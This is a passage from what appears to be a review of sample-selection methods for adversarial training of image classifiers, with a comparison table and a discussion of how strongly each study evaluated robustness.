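| Fan and colleagues | Partly | Yes, by training time | No | No, only PGD with restarts |
| Losch and colleagues | Yes | No | For random subsets | Yes, AutoAttack |
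| Ye and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No, only longer PGD |

Case-aware training is marked "partly" for the random subset because ordinary training already draws its batches at random but, unlike case-aware training, doesn't balance the classes. Class balancing could therefore account for some of the speedup. Ye and colleagues list AutoAttack in their experimental setup but report accuracy only under PGD.

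Losch and colleagues have the strongest evaluation, and they found no clear advantage in choosing hard images over choosing at random. Their result doesn't rule out an advantage for methods that choose again in every batch, because they ranked the images only once, using an ordinary network. A direct test would compare the margin rule with a random quarter over several seeds and evaluate both with AutoAttack. At the speeds Ye and colleagues report, each run would take only a few hours of training.
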